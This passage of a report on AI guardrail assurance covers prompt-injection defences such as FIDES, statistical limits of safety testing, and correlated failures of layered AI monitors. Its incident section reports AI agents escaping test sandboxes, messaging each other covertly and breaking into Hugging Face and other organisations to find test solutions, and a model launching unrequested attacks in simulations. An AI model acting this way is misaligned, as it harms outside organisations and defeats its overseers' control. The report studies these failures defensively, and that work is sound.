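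Gates avoid this problem, but so does a threshold low enough that any single warning causes a refusal. Zabolotnii proves that for yes-or-no warnings, each of which sometimes occurs alone, the two methods make the same decisions exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight.

The contract is a policy design, and Zabolotnii says it is "not a deployed enforcement engine". His tests used synthetic cases, mostly file changes of the kind a coding agent might propose. After he fixed gaps exposed by the first run, the gates stopped all 87 bad changes in his collection. He then had another company's AI model write new cases without seeing the gates, and 35 of 79 bad changes got through. Some of those 35 were errors in the test or fell outside what the detectors were meant to catch. Within the intended scope, the gates missed 16 of 62 bad changes, or 26%. The best-tuned score for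 combining the detectors' warnings missed the same 16, because no detector had flagged them.

### Tracking untrusted data

Detectors matter less if the system can keep untrusted text away from decisions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels all the data an agent handles. One label records whether the data is trusted and another who may read it. Anything the agent produces inherits the restrictions on everything that went into it. For example, a summary of one trusted and one untrusted report is untrusted. If officers A, B and C may read the first report and B, C and D the second, only B and C may read the summary.

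Before any action with serious consequences, a fixed program checks the labels. It permits the action if the decision to take it came only from trusted information. For actions that send data out, it can instead require that every recipient has permission to read the data.

Labels alone would soon leave an agent unable to do much, because once its planning model has read one untrusted email, everything that model decides afterwards is untrusted too. FIDES therefore puts untrusted text in sealed containers. The planning model can pass a container to a tool without reading the text inside, and a separate model that has no tools can extract what the task needs. In the logistics example, the separate model could extract the number of pumps from the depot's message, and the planning model could pass that number to the ordering tool without seeing the message.

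Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with 36 attacks for planting in the data. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, an undefended agent carried out 152 planted instructions. FIDES with its policy checks carried out none. With the checks switched off it carried out 21, so the containers did not provide full protection without enforcement. The price was a large share of the ordinary work, even when nobody was attacking:

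| Tasks completed without an attack | No defence | Policy checks only | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Many of the banking tasks failed because they asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent. This could be a serious problem for a military staff, which spends much of its time acting on documents from other people. The system would need a dependable way to recognise a genuine order and label it as trusted.

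The zero also depends on how the data was labelled. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted whenever at least one attack in the test set used it, so the labels fitted the attacks. On a real network, somebody has to choose the labels without knowing where an attack will come from, and a hostile message labelled "trusted" would get through. The result therefore supports an impossibility claim only under listed assumptions, including correct labels and trustworthy tools. Even under those assumptions, a planted sentence can make the separate model write a false summary, and an agent can misunderstand its user when nobody is attacking.

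An agent that tracks data finishes much less work than an unprotected agent, but needs far fewer approvals than a closely supervised one. In practice, many agents have to ask a person before any action with serious consequences. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents could finish without asking anyone. Using another OpenAI model, o3-mini, an ordinary agent with this requirement finished 24%, FIDES finished 50%, and a successor to FIDES that considers the rules when it plans finished 59%.

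The successor can also ask a person to vouch for a document once, instead of asking for approval of ten actions based on it. That saves time, but a person who overlooks a planted instruction in the document has allowed all ten actions to go ahead. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their main test that the person would catch every attack.

This family of defences has done worse on harder tests. Li and colleagues point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan because of what it finds. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this. In these tasks, some of the instructions in outside text are genuine and useful, such as a request to log in before paying. Almost all of the ten defences they tried either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. Defences that rely on a plan made at the start completed especially few tasks.

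*INFUSE* (2026) adapted two permission-style defences to agents that work by typing operating-system commands. Neither measurably reduced successful attacks, and one of them, Progent, cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% for three of the four models with task-completion measurements. These results cover only those adaptations, but they are a good reason to retest a defence when moving it to a new kind of agent.

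Secrecy labels cause another problem on a network that handles classified material. If the logistics agent reads one secret report to choose a safe route, the system will treat everything the agent writes afterwards as secret, including a routine note to a supplier. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how such labels spread through teams of agents. The labels spread less when agents could pass information directly to whoever needed it, when the team was larger, and when a few agents had all the sensitive tools.

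However, larger teams are harder to watch. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 links and twenty have 190. No arrangement that Gregory and colleagues tried prevented the labels from spreading, so they conclude that such systems also need a safe way to lower a label. In government, lowering a label means declassifying information, and each decision to declassify creates another chance of a leak. The simulation counted how many actions became sensitive and did not use a language model, so it does not show how much useful work a real agency would lose.

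### Boundaries that did not hold

All these limits assume that the agent cannot bypass the enforcement point. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, an environment meant to be separate from the internet and the company's other systems. The agents were supposed to have network access only for installing software packages, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*. They reached the open internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find solutions to the test.

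The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 July, about a week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that agents from its own test were probably responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

*OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes earlier signs of trouble. In May, agents used internal software in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they caused an outage of that software. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

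Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, told SC Media that boundaries must be outside the agent's reasoning. OpenAI's sandbox met that condition but still failed. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said that a test like OpenAI's belongs in an environment with no internet connection.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that were supposed to keep them away from real organisations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests were wrongly configured, and the earliest took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure.

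Meta disclosed a similar incident around the same time, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company*, and Google has also had a test incident. A report that something similar happened is of limited use as evidence unless outsiders also learn what the company believed its boundary would stop, what got past it, and how long the company took to notice.

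Another incident involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the assumption that OpenAI's agents would stay out of systems that nobody had authorised them to use. A Medicare portal was accessed on 18 June. OpenAI learned of the access in August, at least six weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event. For most of that time, the government could not have considered the access when it judged the safety of the portal or of OpenAI's products.

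Hugging Face had its own security staff and noticed the attack on its own. If an agent on a classified network reads files it should not, there may be no outside victim to notice, so discovery would depend entirely on internal monitoring. An agency should therefore ask how long a breach could go unnoticed, as well as how strong the boundary is.

### What an incident can prove

A single escape refutes the claim that agents in a particular sandbox can't reach the internet. The Hugging Face incident refuted it for OpenAI's sandbox as it was in July, but not for another company's sandbox or for a classified network with no physical connection to the internet. Still, OpenAI had good reason to want its isolation to work and was wrong about it, so a developer's belief that a boundary is secure is weak evidence. Attempts to break out of the actual system would be better evidence. According to its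 report, OpenAI now plans regular automated security tests of its research infrastructure.

We can't calculate a failure rate from these incidents because nobody has published how many comparable runs there were, including those in which nothing went wrong, and some escapes may still be undiscovered. Three escapes in 300 test runs would be a rate of 1%, and three in 3 million would be one in a million, but the news reports would look the same. A company that searches its logs carefully and discloses what it finds may also appear less safe than one that doesn't look.

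The Hugging Face incident also provides no direct evidence about OpenAI's filters. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI reports that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe, which may be true but was not tested in this incident.

The same caution applies to tests by AISI, the British institute. In September, it reported on simulations in which GPT-6 Astra ran without OpenAI's cyber classifiers. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These figures measure how often the classifiers would have an attack to stop. If they missed 1% of the attacks, about 0.3% of Astra's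 runs would still end in one, and if they missed half, almost 15% would. AISI would have to repeat the simulations with the classifiers switched on to find out how many attacks they miss.

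## How much testing or service would show that failures are rare?

Suppose AISI repeated its simulations with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched on, and no attack got through. The classifiers might stop every attack, or they might miss a few that the runs didn't happen to include. More runs make the second explanation less likely, and a short calculation shows by how much.

### What a clean test shows

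Assume that every trial has the same probability of failure, *p*, whatever happened in the other trials. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that fails once in 100 uses would get through 100 trials without a failure about 37% of the time, so a clean result that short shows little. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

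(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 0.3%, which means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true failure rate is below 0.3%.

| Claim to support | Clean trials needed | Time at 1,000 trials a day |
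|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 | About 300 | 7 hours |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 3 days |
| Fewer than 1 in a million | About 3 million | 8 years |
| Fewer than 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 8,200 years |

A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so supporting a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 trials would take about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000. Supporting a claim that an intelligence assistant leaks restricted material in at most one summary in 100,000 would take about 300,000 summaries without a leak, and someone would have to check every summary. Even if the X-62A had made all 21 test flights without a failure and with its system unchanged, the limit would still have been about 13% per flight.

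### The limits that engineers described in 1993

Civil aviation requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the 3/*n* rule, a test would have to run for about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure to show that a system meets the requirement.

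Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

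Fixing faults as they appear does not save enough time. The faults that show up most often are fixed first, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini compared estimates from a command and control system's test data after the 40th failure and after the 130th. The estimated average time between failures had grown by a factor of 3.7, but the total testing time had grown by a factor of almost 12. A bad fix can also add a fault worse than the one it removed.

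Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely have to act and that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day in service and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 months. This exception covers some guardrails. An emergency shutdown may have to work once in several years, and a computer can send a content filter three million requests in a few days. However, a person or program has to judge whether each result was right. In the retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini write that cheap simulation has made very long tests feasible, so the main doubt is now whether the test equipment and the program that marks the answers are trustworthy.

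Littlewood and Strigini say they are not setting a fixed numerical limit on the reliability that can be shown for all software. The limit depends on the system, the money available for tests and what else engineers know about it. If they still cannot show that the system meets its requirement, the options are to deploy it with limited confidence, not to deploy it, or to lower the requirement openly. Lowering the requirement is a political decision about acceptable risk, and Littlewood and Strigini want people to treat it as one instead of stretching the evidence. Military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones because they may depend on sophisticated technology for protection from the enemy, even though simple designs are better for protecting against a system's own faults.

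### Adding what engineers know about the design

The 3/*n* rule ignores the system's design. Engineers who have examined the design may have good reason to believe that it has no dangerous fault. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that belief with test results, and makes the most pessimistic assumption wherever the belief leaves something unspecified. Researchers at City, University of London, developed much of this method. Their work includes *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues.

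In the version that Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, describe, the assessor supplies one number, *θ*, the probability before testing that the system will never fail in the intended use. With the remaining probability, 1 − *θ*, the system has some fault and fails with an unknown probability *q* each time. After *n* clean trials, the expected probability of failure on the next one is

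(1 − *θ*)*q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ ÷ [*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

The assessor then uses whichever *q* makes the result largest. This worst value lies between the extremes, at slightly more than 1/*n* if *θ* is high. A system with a very high *q* would almost certainly have failed during the test, and a very low *q* does little harm.

With *θ* = 0.9 and 1,000 clean trials, the worst *q* is about 0.00104. A system with that *q* would pass all 1,000 trials about 35% of the time. The clean result therefore reduces the probability that the system has a fault from 10% to about 3.8%. Multiplying 3.8% by 0.00104 gives an expected failure probability of about 4 in 100,000.

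An assessor with no view about the design might instead treat every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After the same test, the answer would be about one in 1,000, or 25 times higher. The benefit of design evidence grows quickly as *θ* gets closer to 1:

| Prior probability that the system never fails | Worst case after 1,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed for a worst case of 1 in a million |
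|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 in 100,000 | About 280,000 |
| 90% | 4 in 100,000 | About 39,000 |
| 99% | 0.4 in 100,000 | About 3,700 |

These figures are expected values, so they are not directly comparable with the 95% limits above.

A uniform prior can also be dangerously optimistic. Suppose an assessor accepts the 90% chance that the system has no faults, and treats all failure probabilities as equally likely in the other 10%. This seems cautious because it means that a faulty system fails half the time on average, but Strigini and Povyakalo call this kind of caution deceptive. A system that failed so often would fail almost at once, so a short test without failures seems to rule it out. After 1,000 trials without failure, the estimated probability of failure on the next trial is about one in 9 million. The worst case for the same evidence is about 350 times higher.

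One failure invalidates the argument that a system never fails. The assessor then has to assume that the failure probability is very high until someone finds the cause and makes a new case. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage, because people normally withdraw a supposedly faultless product when it fails.

### Where the prior confidence could come from

The calculation is only as reliable as the value used for *θ*. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of evidence for it. A team may have used the same process to build a series of similar products that turned out to have no dangerous faults. Or engineers may know from experience what share of faults their checks catch and roughly how many faults such a program contains before the checks. They do not think an expert's feeling is enough. People estimate probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the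 results, as weather forecasters do, and nobody gets that kind of feedback about very reliable software.

A track record has to be long to support a high *θ*. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an assessor who starts with no opinion about a method. After *s* successes in *s* projects, the probability that the next will succeed is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + 2). It would take eight successes to justify 90% and 98 to justify 99%. Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the new product is like the old ones and that the old ones were faultless, when all anyone knows is that they have not failed yet.

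Even a mathematical proof leaves some doubt, because it covers a description of the system, which may be wrong. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. By 2011 the tools had improved, but the two researchers complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Without such a record, it is hard to say whether a proof justifies a *θ* of 90% or 99.9%.

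For an AI content filter, *θ* is zero. Anthropic's nuclear classifier missed some harmful prompts in its own test, so nobody can claim that it never fails. *θ* can be high only for the simple parts of a guardrail, such as a program that compares a report's label with a reader's permissions, or a check that keeps an aircraft inside a boundary. This is a statistical reason for putting simple guards around an AI system, since prior confidence can shorten the testing of the guard but not of the model.

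A claim of very low risk can also hide the doubt about itself. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, imagine a safety case that puts the failure probability at one in a billion. If the case has a 99% chance of being right, and the true figure could be as high as one in 1,000 if it is wrong, the expected risk is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

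This is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance of a mistake, so lowering the claimed figure to one in a trillion would barely change the result. Bishop and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases in which careful assessments were badly wrong.

### Why military use breaks the assumptions

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. An electronic warfare unit might test a drone's guardrail on 3,000 flights without jamming and see no failures. If one real mission in ten involves jamming and the guardrail always fails under it, the true failure rate is at least 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% limit that the test seemed to support. Littlewood and Strigini say that engineers have no way to measure how demanding one environment is compared with another, so they can't use results from one to predict failure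 rates in the other. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, note that "proven-in-use" is a familiar argument when authorities accept or license critical systems. A military buyer who hears this argument can ask where the system was used and whether it was used in combat.

The trials may also be less independent than they look. If testers write 30 prompts and have software reword each one 100 times, they get 3,000 trials. But if all the versions of a prompt pass or fail together, those trials count as only 30, and the limit is about 10% instead of 0.1%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations can, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence.

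A long service record without failures does not necessarily show that failures are rare. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a runtime monitor that can override a self-driving car. They calculated the worst-case confidence that the monitor fails less than once in 100 decisions, for an assessor who doubts that successive results are independent. As failure-free results accumulated, this confidence rose at first and then fell towards zero. A very long failure-free run can mean that the monitor is good, but it can also mean that conditions have stayed easy. The same could be true of ten years of peacetime service without a failure.

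Updates restart the count of uses. Salako and Muhammad say their results apply only between significant changes to the software or its surroundings. An agency that uses an assistant 300 times a day and gets a new model every week collects about 2,100 uses of each version, so the 95% limit on the failure rate never falls below one in 700, however many years the service runs. Other statistical methods can count some of the evidence from an old version, but the assessor then needs a reason to believe the new one is no worse. Such a reason is hard to find for a retrained language model, because small changes in training can change its behaviour in situations nobody tested.

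A count of failures includes only the ones that staff notice. If they detect one failure in ten, 3,000 uses with no detected failure support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, not 0.1%. If nobody knows what share they detect, the count supports no limit. Disclosing a secret to the wrong person or nudging an analyst towards a wrong conclusion may leave no trace, so a log with no failures is weak evidence unless someone has checked a random sample of the cases that the guardrail let through.

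Interventions are also hard to judge, because when a monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how engineers use data recorded just before the braking to reconstruct what would have happened without it, but the answer depends on their model of how everyone else would have behaved.

Logs should also distinguish misses from false alarms. An assessor who knows only that one failure occurred may calculate that a moderate amount of failure-free operation will restore 95% confidence. That calculation is meant to be conservative, but it can be optimistic because it leaves out the type of failure. When Salako and Muhammad took account of the two types in one example, the worst case needed about a thousand times more failure-free operation. With weaker prior evidence, no amount was enough.

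### An attacker does not choose at random

The probability *p* in these calculations is an average over the inputs in the test, but an attacker needs only one input that works and can reuse it. If a filter faces ten million equally likely requests and fails on exactly one, three million random tests would probably find no failures. That result would support the claim that fewer than one request in a million gets through. The claim would be true, but an attacker who knew the one bad request would still succeed every time.

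A failure that would take millions of random guesses to find may take an attacker far fewer, because attackers study which attempts came close, change the wording, share methods and automate the repetitive work. The average failure rate therefore does not determine how long a search takes. If two filters each fail on one request in a million, but one filter's failures are scattered unpredictably and the other's all follow from a simple trick, the second would be much easier to break.

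The average still matters for mistakes that nobody provokes, such as an honest analyst's summary that accidentally includes restricted material. But the inputs may not be random even when the users are honest. The logistics officer who asked for water pumps was honest, but the message from the depot could have come from an enemy. The proof for a backup controller avoids this problem because it covers every command the AI could send, including any that an enemy chose.

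For everything without such a proof, the main evidence comes from red teams, people who try to defeat a safeguard on the owner's behalf. Red teams spent 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's latest filter and found no universal method, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. Applying the 3/*n* rule to those hours requires assuming that such attackers find universal methods at a constant average rate. The 95% upper limit would then be about one per 570 hours, roughly what 14 people work in a week. Even on this favourable assumption, the result would not rule out a successful attack by a foreign intelligence service, which could easily assign that many people.

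The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Attackers learn as they go, a new automated tool can do in an hour what used to take a month, and the most skilled attackers may not work for bounties. Red-team hours therefore support a narrower performance claim, that people with stated skills, access and tools did not get past the filter in a stated time. For that claim to be useful, the testers should have at least the access that a real enemy could get, including a copy of the filter to practise on if it might leak.

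A successful attack is easier to interpret than a test that finds nothing. It proves that the attack is possible with no more effort than the testers used. If the same team tests two versions under the same rules, the difference in time shows which is harder to break, as in AISI's comparison of ten minutes with seven hours. Operators can also compare the time an attack takes with how quickly they respond. A filter that takes 20 hours to defeat may protect a system well if the attempts are easy to detect and staff close the account within one hour, but not if the attacker can rehearse on a private copy and needs only one attempt on the real network.

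### Releasing a system in stages

If testing before release cannot show that failures are rare enough, an operator can start with a few uses and expand only while nothing goes wrong. Companies already do this widely with self-driving vehicles, and *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes the approach mathematically. Strigini (2021) cites a RAND calculation that, before release, test cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to support a rate of about one death per 100 million miles. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night.

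The formula of Strigini and Povyakalo shows how fast an operator could expand. With a *θ* of 90% and no failures so far, the worst-case chance of at least one failure in the next stage depends on its size:

| Uses in the next stage, compared with all clean uses so far | Worst-case chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 0.4% |
| As many | 2.6% |
| Ten times as many | 7.3% |

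Small steps keep the risk of each stage low and let the operator stop after a failure, before the system is widely used. But the first stage has no record of failure-free use behind it. Its worst-case risk is the full 10% doubt about the design, so it belongs where a failure would do little damage. A summary assistant could begin with reports that every user may read, and an agent could begin by proposing orders that a clerk places by hand.

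Starting a staged release with easy cases provides little evidence about how the system will handle hard ones. Each expansion may bring in new users, more sensitive reports or a tougher environment, and the earlier record is relevant only to the extent that the new conditions resemble the old. An enemy who finds a weakness during the first stage also has good reason to hide it and exploit it once the system is widely used. Staged release is therefore much better at finding accidental failures than at showing that a system can withstand an attack.

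A staged approach also depends on surviving any failure that ends a stage. For an AI system that advises on a nuclear alert, a small first stage does not limit the worst outcome, because one false warning that leaders believe could be enough to cause it.

For systems that are too important to fail, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using early warnings and near misses as evidence. One way to collect them is to run the system in shadow mode, where it receives real data but nobody acts on its output. Engineers can then count how often it would have raised a false alarm, without risking a war. Because the data contain almost no real attacks, this doesn't show how often the system would miss one. That evidence has to come from simulations whose realism nobody can fully check.

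## Do several layers give more confidence than one?

If testing can't show that one guardrail fails rarely enough, adding a second seems to make a low failure rate easier to show. Suppose engineers run 3,000 trials on each of two guardrails and see no failures, enough to support a claim that each fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If they could multiply the two rates, the pair would fail together less than once in a million uses, and they would need only 6,000 trials instead of the three million that a direct test requires.

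Engineers call the use of several protective layers defence in depth. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend it for systems that contain AI and relate it to the "Swiss cheese" model, in which every layer has holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. Multiplying the layers' failure rates to estimate how often they all fail assumes that each layer fails independently of the others. Layers that share a weakness can fail together, which is called a common-cause failure.

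### Why miss rates do not multiply

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of violations. If their failures were independent, both would miss 1%. But some violations are harder to recognise than others. The table assumes that a tenth of them are hard and that the filters fail independently within each group:

| Violations | Share of all violations | One filter misses | Both filters miss |
|---|---|---|---|
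| Hard | 10% | 91% | 82.8% |
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 8.3% |

The second filter catches only 17% of the violations the first misses. Ten such filters would all miss 3.9% of violations, although multiplying their individual miss rates would give one in ten billion. An attacker who knew which requests were hard for the filters to catch would send only those, and two filters would miss 83% of them.

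Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved the general result for separately written programs. They gave each input *x* a difficulty *θ*(*x*), the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. For two programs picked at random, the average chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

In the example, the squared mean is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0729, which add up to 0.0829, or about 8.3%. A variance can't be negative, so on average the pair never does better than multiplication predicts, and it does equally well only if every input is equally difficult. This happens even if the programmers never meet or copy from each other.

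The formula applies to layers that people build in similar ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to deliberately different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures how far the two patterns rise and fall together and can be negative:

P(both fail) = (mean of *θ*₁ × mean of *θ*₂) + covariance of *θ*₁ and *θ*₂

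If each filter still misses 91% of its own hard tenth and 1% of the rest, the result depends on how much the two hard tenths overlap:

| Overlap between the hard cases | Both filters miss |
|---|---|
| The same cases are hard for both | 8.3% |
| The overlap is what chance would produce | 1.0% |
| No case is hard for both | 0.2% |

Two different filters can therefore do better than two independent ones. However, *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) notes that experimental evidence about deliberately different programs is scarce, so a designer can't assume that a new method will have different hard cases.

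### Separately written programs that failed together

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, measured how often separate programs fail together. They had 27 students at two US universities separately write the same program, which uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random cases.

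Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. This happened on 1,255 cases, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California, Irvine failed on every one of those cases, so using the Irvine program as a backup would have prevented none of those failures.

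Many of the shared mistakes came from the geometry. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Some programmers forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Experience did not prevent shared mistakes, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

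Knight and Leveson tested one short program on one problem and warned that the result might not extend to others. They concluded that assuming independence can overstate the benefit of multiple versions, not that multiple versions are useless.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write code. It used five coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entrance test. If the programs had failed independently, joint failures would have been expected in 115 cases, but they occurred in 429. In the most common mistake, a program calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages helped little. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages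 whose failures could be compared, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same cases.

Combining programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three programs vote, the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of the failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. Voting gave little protection when two of the three programs shared a mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times per million cases.

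Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reached a similar view of the older evidence in *Modeling software design diversity*. Using different versions clearly brings some improvement, but researchers disagree about how much, and the reliability of any particular combination is hard to work out.

### When one language model checks another

An AI model that monitors another may have been trained on much of the same text and may have trouble with the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Models agreed more often if they shared a developer or base architecture, or were individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Its preliminary analysis suggested that using a different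 architecture may not prevent this. Upgrading both the agent and its monitor could therefore reduce the errors of each but make the remaining errors more likely to coincide.

Buying the monitor from another company may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Some correlation is expected, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong, but the usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, according to the paper.

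*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) is the closest of these tests to a guardrail. It compared language models with specialised models at grading work against written criteria. The language models also made nearly all the errors that one specialised model made with confidence. Passing cases from one kind of model to the other brought only small gains.

None of these studies measured how often two monitors miss the same prohibited action by an agent, so their figures can't replace a test of an actual guardrail. But they give a buyer good reason to reject a combined miss rate calculated by multiplying the monitors' individual rates, unless the supplier has measured how often the monitors miss the same action.

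### A panel of AI reviewers

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a layered guardrail that accounts for shared errors. The system reviews changes that agents want to make to cloud infrastructure, the rented computers and databases that many organisations run on. In one example, an agent that needs disk space decides to delete a folder called "active". The agent has permission and the command is valid, but the folder holds the only usable backups.

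Under the proposal, the agent can't make the change itself. It submits the change with a record of its evidence, and control software scores the possible consequences, such as how many resources the change affects and whether it is reversible. The software then picks two, four or seven AI reviewers from different model families and gives each a role, such as security auditor or backup specialist. The reviewers can't make changes either. They sign their votes, which the software weights by each reviewer's past reliability, and reviewers in certain roles can veto a change. A separate gate carries out the change only after checking the signatures and the result of the vote.

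To reduce shared errors, the software estimates how strongly the past mistakes of each pair of reviewers correlate, and excludes pairs above a limit. The limit is stricter for more dangerous changes. Without good data, the software treats the mistakes of models from the same family as highly correlated.

He and Yu, who both work at OpenKedge, the maker of the underlying control software, tested the system on invented scenarios:

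| Arrangement | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules only | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent checks its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several reviewers using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full panel, but with generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |
| Full panel without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Full panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Several reviewers that all used the same compact model did no better than an agent checking itself, though the comparison is not entirely fair because that model may have been weaker. Giving reviewers specialised roles made a large difference, perhaps because a reviewer told to look for lost backups is more likely to notice them.

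The 0.3% figure amounts to about two approvals in 600 runs, which covered only 120 unsafe scenarios, each repeated five times. Even if all 120 scenarios were independent and the panel made no mistakes, the 95% upper limit on the rate of unsafe approvals would be about 2.5%. He and Yu also generated the scenarios from templates and labelled them using their own rules. The main comparison is with an agent that checks its own work, so it doesn't show how much a panel adds over a single capable reviewer with the right role.

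He and Yu also simulated stronger correlations between the reviewers' errors. The panel approved 0.1% of unsafe changes with no correlation, 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5, and 8.4% at full correlation. Knowing how much the panel protects therefore requires a good estimate of the correlation, but the test had only 100 scenarios, of which 30 were unsafe. A reviewer that misses one unsafe change in ten would make about three such mistakes in 30, far too few to show how often it misses the same changes as another reviewer.

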